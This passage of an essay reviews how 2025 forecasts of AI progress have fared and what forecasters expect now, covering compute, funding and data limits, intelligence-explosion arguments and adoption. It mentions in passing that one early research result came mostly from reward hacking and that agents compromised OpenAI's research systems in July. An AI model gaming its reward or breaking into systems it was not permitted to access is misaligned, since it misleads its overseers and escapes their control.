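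Alexander gives two reasons why the wait could be shorter. The first is that the number of AI researchers is growing quickly, and AI now helps them. The second is that he thinks companies ignore other paradigms only because scaling still works. If it stopped, he thinks they would try the proposals they already have and find one that works within months. The second reason is weaker, because on his own list of landmarks 43 years separate the multi-layer network of 1967 from modern deep learning, although slow computers may have caused much of that delay.

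*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives some reason to think AI could speed up the search for a new architecture. Patel recounts AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many already knew about attention and what it could do. Current models are good at combining known ideas and trying them persistently, so they might find a similar overlooked combination.

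Researchers will find a suitable architecture sooner if a quick experiment can show that it works. They can measure a small network's loss within days, but testing whether a model gets better at maintaining a codebase over a year takes a year. They can shorten the test by replaying the recorded history of an old project, as SWE-Bench-CL does with sequences of repairs. But that history contains only the problems that people's designs caused, and the agent's designs might have caused different ones.

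## How have earlier forecasts fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

Forecasts from 2025 are now old enough to check. Ruthenis and Lunt, who both expected a plateau, made predictions specific enough to score, and so did several people who expected rapid progress.

### Ruthenis's forecast

In March 2025, Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Ruthenis expected this pattern to continue through GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, which would bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps".

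This prediction has failed. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an open question rather than a benchmark problem. Ruthenis had also imagined GPT-6 as a "10000x" model that OpenAI might train by 2029, but it arrived in 2026 after a far smaller increase in computing power. Ruthenis also doubted that reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought would lead to AI solving mathematics, so it is a weak defense of the prediction to say that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

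Ruthenis also expected reports of AI making innovations on its own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. That fairly described some early reports. In one, most of the improvement came from reward hacking, and in another, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew had an easy solution. Neither explanation fits the faster algorithm for 3-SAT, which much of the field had assumed could not exist.

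Ruthenis was too optimistic about one test, expecting models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 40%, and it reached 94% only in September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026).

Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of the forecast might no longer hold, but did not define "solved". AI has not fully solved mathematics, since P versus NP is still open, but it has settled several of the most famous problems. That is closer to the exception than to what Ruthenis expected.

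Two predictions could still prove right. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over in any meaningful way to work that is hard to check. Models have improved at some of this work, but they remain much weaker at it than at work that is easy to check. The forecast that current methods will not produce autonomous engineers extends into the 2030s, so nobody can score it yet. Ruthenis expected human-level AI to come by a different route, not after a very long wait, and guessed that the missing ideas would take 5 to 15 years.

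### Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027

Lunt gave a single deadline, which is 13 months away. Some of the predictions have already failed, since later events cannot undo a breakthrough.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Failed, because of the 3-SAT algorithm |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Failed on most readings, since agents compromised OpenAI's research systems in July |
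| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | Probably failed, if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | In doubt, with large gains at some companies but only 30% more software releases |
| People broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau | Wrong so far |
| AI stays on task much longer without supervision | Already true |
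| Models still write their chains of thought as text | Standing, as far as companies have disclosed |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Standing |
| AI has not taken large numbers of jobs outside a few fields | Standing |
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or programmers | Too early to judge |
| AI cannot write original jokes or find great business ideas | No agreed way to judge |

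The failed prediction about breakthroughs matters most because it followed directly from Lunt's theory that transformers are bad at deep thinking. The predictions about jobs and full automation are weaker evidence for the theory, because people who expected rapid progress made similar ones. In 2025, for example, Todd expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while.

### AI 2027

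The best-known forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the group. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

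The scenario described what its authors thought most likely, which is different from their median forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave even odds that an AI able to outperform the best human programmers would exist by 2030.

Lunt objected that the precise dates rested on guesses. For instance, the forecasters assumed that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and that the AI researcher would work 25 times as fast. Dividing 19 years by 25 gives about nine months. Lunt saw no reason to assume 19 years instead of one month or 1,000 years.

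Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, events had covered 12 months of the scenario in 16 months. They thought the part about coding in early 2026 was very accurate, but China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, the leading companies' security was worse, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. Revenue had grown faster than they expected. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point, by Todd's figures.

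The authors graded their own forecasts, and the result depends on the measures they chose. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that the scenario had AI reliably completing 11-hour tasks by July 2026, about 44 times as long as the tasks it reliably completes in OpenAI's real research. Even if every forecast so far had been correct, that would be weak evidence for the rest of the scenario, because it predicted gradual progress in 2025 and 2026 and an intelligence explosion only afterwards.

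The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts much later and then much earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029. It had moved to mid-2028 by April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August.

### Forecasts that were too slow

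On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure for any model by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the result would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra added a few hours in case the recent trend was faster.

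By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts.

The January forecast may not have been wrong, because METR's February estimate is imprecise. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 80 hours in December, far above the original range. But starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the same growth gives about 36 hours, which is within that range.

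Cotra also suggested that time horizons may matter less once they reach a few weeks. Most software projects that take people months divide into smaller jobs. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might take two months.

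Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
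| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

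Todd had given only a 7% chance of the last of these by the end of 2027. The errors arose partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

One wrong assumption about the pace of progress would produce most of these misses, so they are not independent. The tests in the table also cover work that a program can grade. On one question about wider effects, most forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now.

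### What could slow the next generations?

The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the slower rate, a hundredfold increase takes about five years instead of two and a half. A developer can still expand its biggest training run faster than the chip supply grows by giving it a larger share of the chips, but that share can't grow indefinitely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and lists it as one reason progress might be slower than he predicts.

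Money could also run short. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Revenue has helped to cover the rising cost so far. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that growth at the leading company will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If revenue grew more slowly than the cost of training, companies would depend more on investors' patience.

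The third possible shortage is of human text. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, a training run 100 times larger needs roughly ten times as much text. Developers can replace some human text with text that models write. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works well in mathematics and coding, where a model can produce many problems and solutions and developers can keep only those that pass a check. Without such a check, AI will probably need new methods that learn more from fewer examples.

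A shortage of text would therefore slow progress most on open-ended work, where the sceptics expect gains to shrink. Lifland guesses that including data in the group's model would make its forecast dates only a little later.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

AI that helps build better AI could outweigh these limits. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would build a better successor faster than the last did, and AI would far surpass people within a few years or even months.

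Naam expects very rapid progress but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the argument, an improvement of one unit speeds up research enough to bring a further r units, which bring another r², and so on. If r is less than 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − r). A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so the feedback adds 11% to 25% in total to each improvement and then dies away.

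Naam cites OpenAI's data, in which AI could automate only short pieces of research. Naam also expects each increase in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. In September, Naam added that there was no sign of acceleration. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which weakens that last point but not the others.

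Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, criticised METR's finding for lacking rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR did rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use it for experiments and for running agents.

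An intelligence explosion requires research to keep speeding up, so a single doubling of its speed is not enough. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that progress can become infinitely fast, in the mathematical sense, only if the time needed to build each generation shrinks towards zero. If the first generation takes 12 months and each one takes half as long as the last, the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. But if training and testing each model takes at least a month, 100 generations take at least 100 months. Progress could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinitely fast, and that might be enough to transform the world.

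Dwarkesh Patel makes the main opposing argument in a passage quoted by Noahpinion. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. Both fields contain many overlooked ideas that a persistent system could find. The comparison works less well for choosing a research programme. Naam notes that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely alone.

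### What forecasters expect now

One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. Another is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the first would probably arrive in 2027 and gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

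METR's investigation of Anthropic was their biggest single reason. They calculated from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. These forecasters already expected fast progress, but if METR is right, it was faster than they expected. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

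If a forecast moves by three years largely because of one heavily redacted report, it is only as reliable as that report. Even Cotra wants far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi thinks shorter forecasts are right but worries that some people are overreacting.

Others chose different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports the odds that Anthropic's Jack Clark gives for an AI that can build its own successor. Earlier in the year, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but announced a change of mind on November 13. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27.

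| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| TheZvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | AI that can build its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
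| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is the milestone closest to the review claim. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

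A simple version of their calculation starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

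The present speed-up from AI is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at fourfold in an April survey, while METR's experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold. METR thinks its experiment underestimated the effect because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting the forecast from a 1.04-fold speed-up, with everything else unchanged, moves the date to the spring of 2030.

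The arrival of an Automated Coder would not quite refute the review claim. A company might prefer agents to engineers because agents produce far more code, even if each line was less reliable than reviewed human code. It might also keep some people to read the most important parts of the code.

### Capability or adoption?

Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about capability, particularly whether AI research will speed itself up or run into diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers soon enough that results over the next year or two should favour one side.

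Other disagreements are mostly about adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will influence the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They also think models are falling further behind on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones, so their disagreement is partly about capability too.

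Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. Someone who agreed with his dates for capability but expected regulators and employers to move slowly could forecast very little change in most offices before the 2040s.

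The distinction between model improvement and economic change also affects how people judge past forecasts. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and that this makes the lack of economic disruption more puzzling. Slow economic change is weak evidence that models have stopped improving, and companies may not reorganise around them soon even if they improve rapidly.

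Even if the sceptics are wrong and agents can maintain a large system without human readers, a bank might go on paying people to read code because its regulator or insurer requires it.
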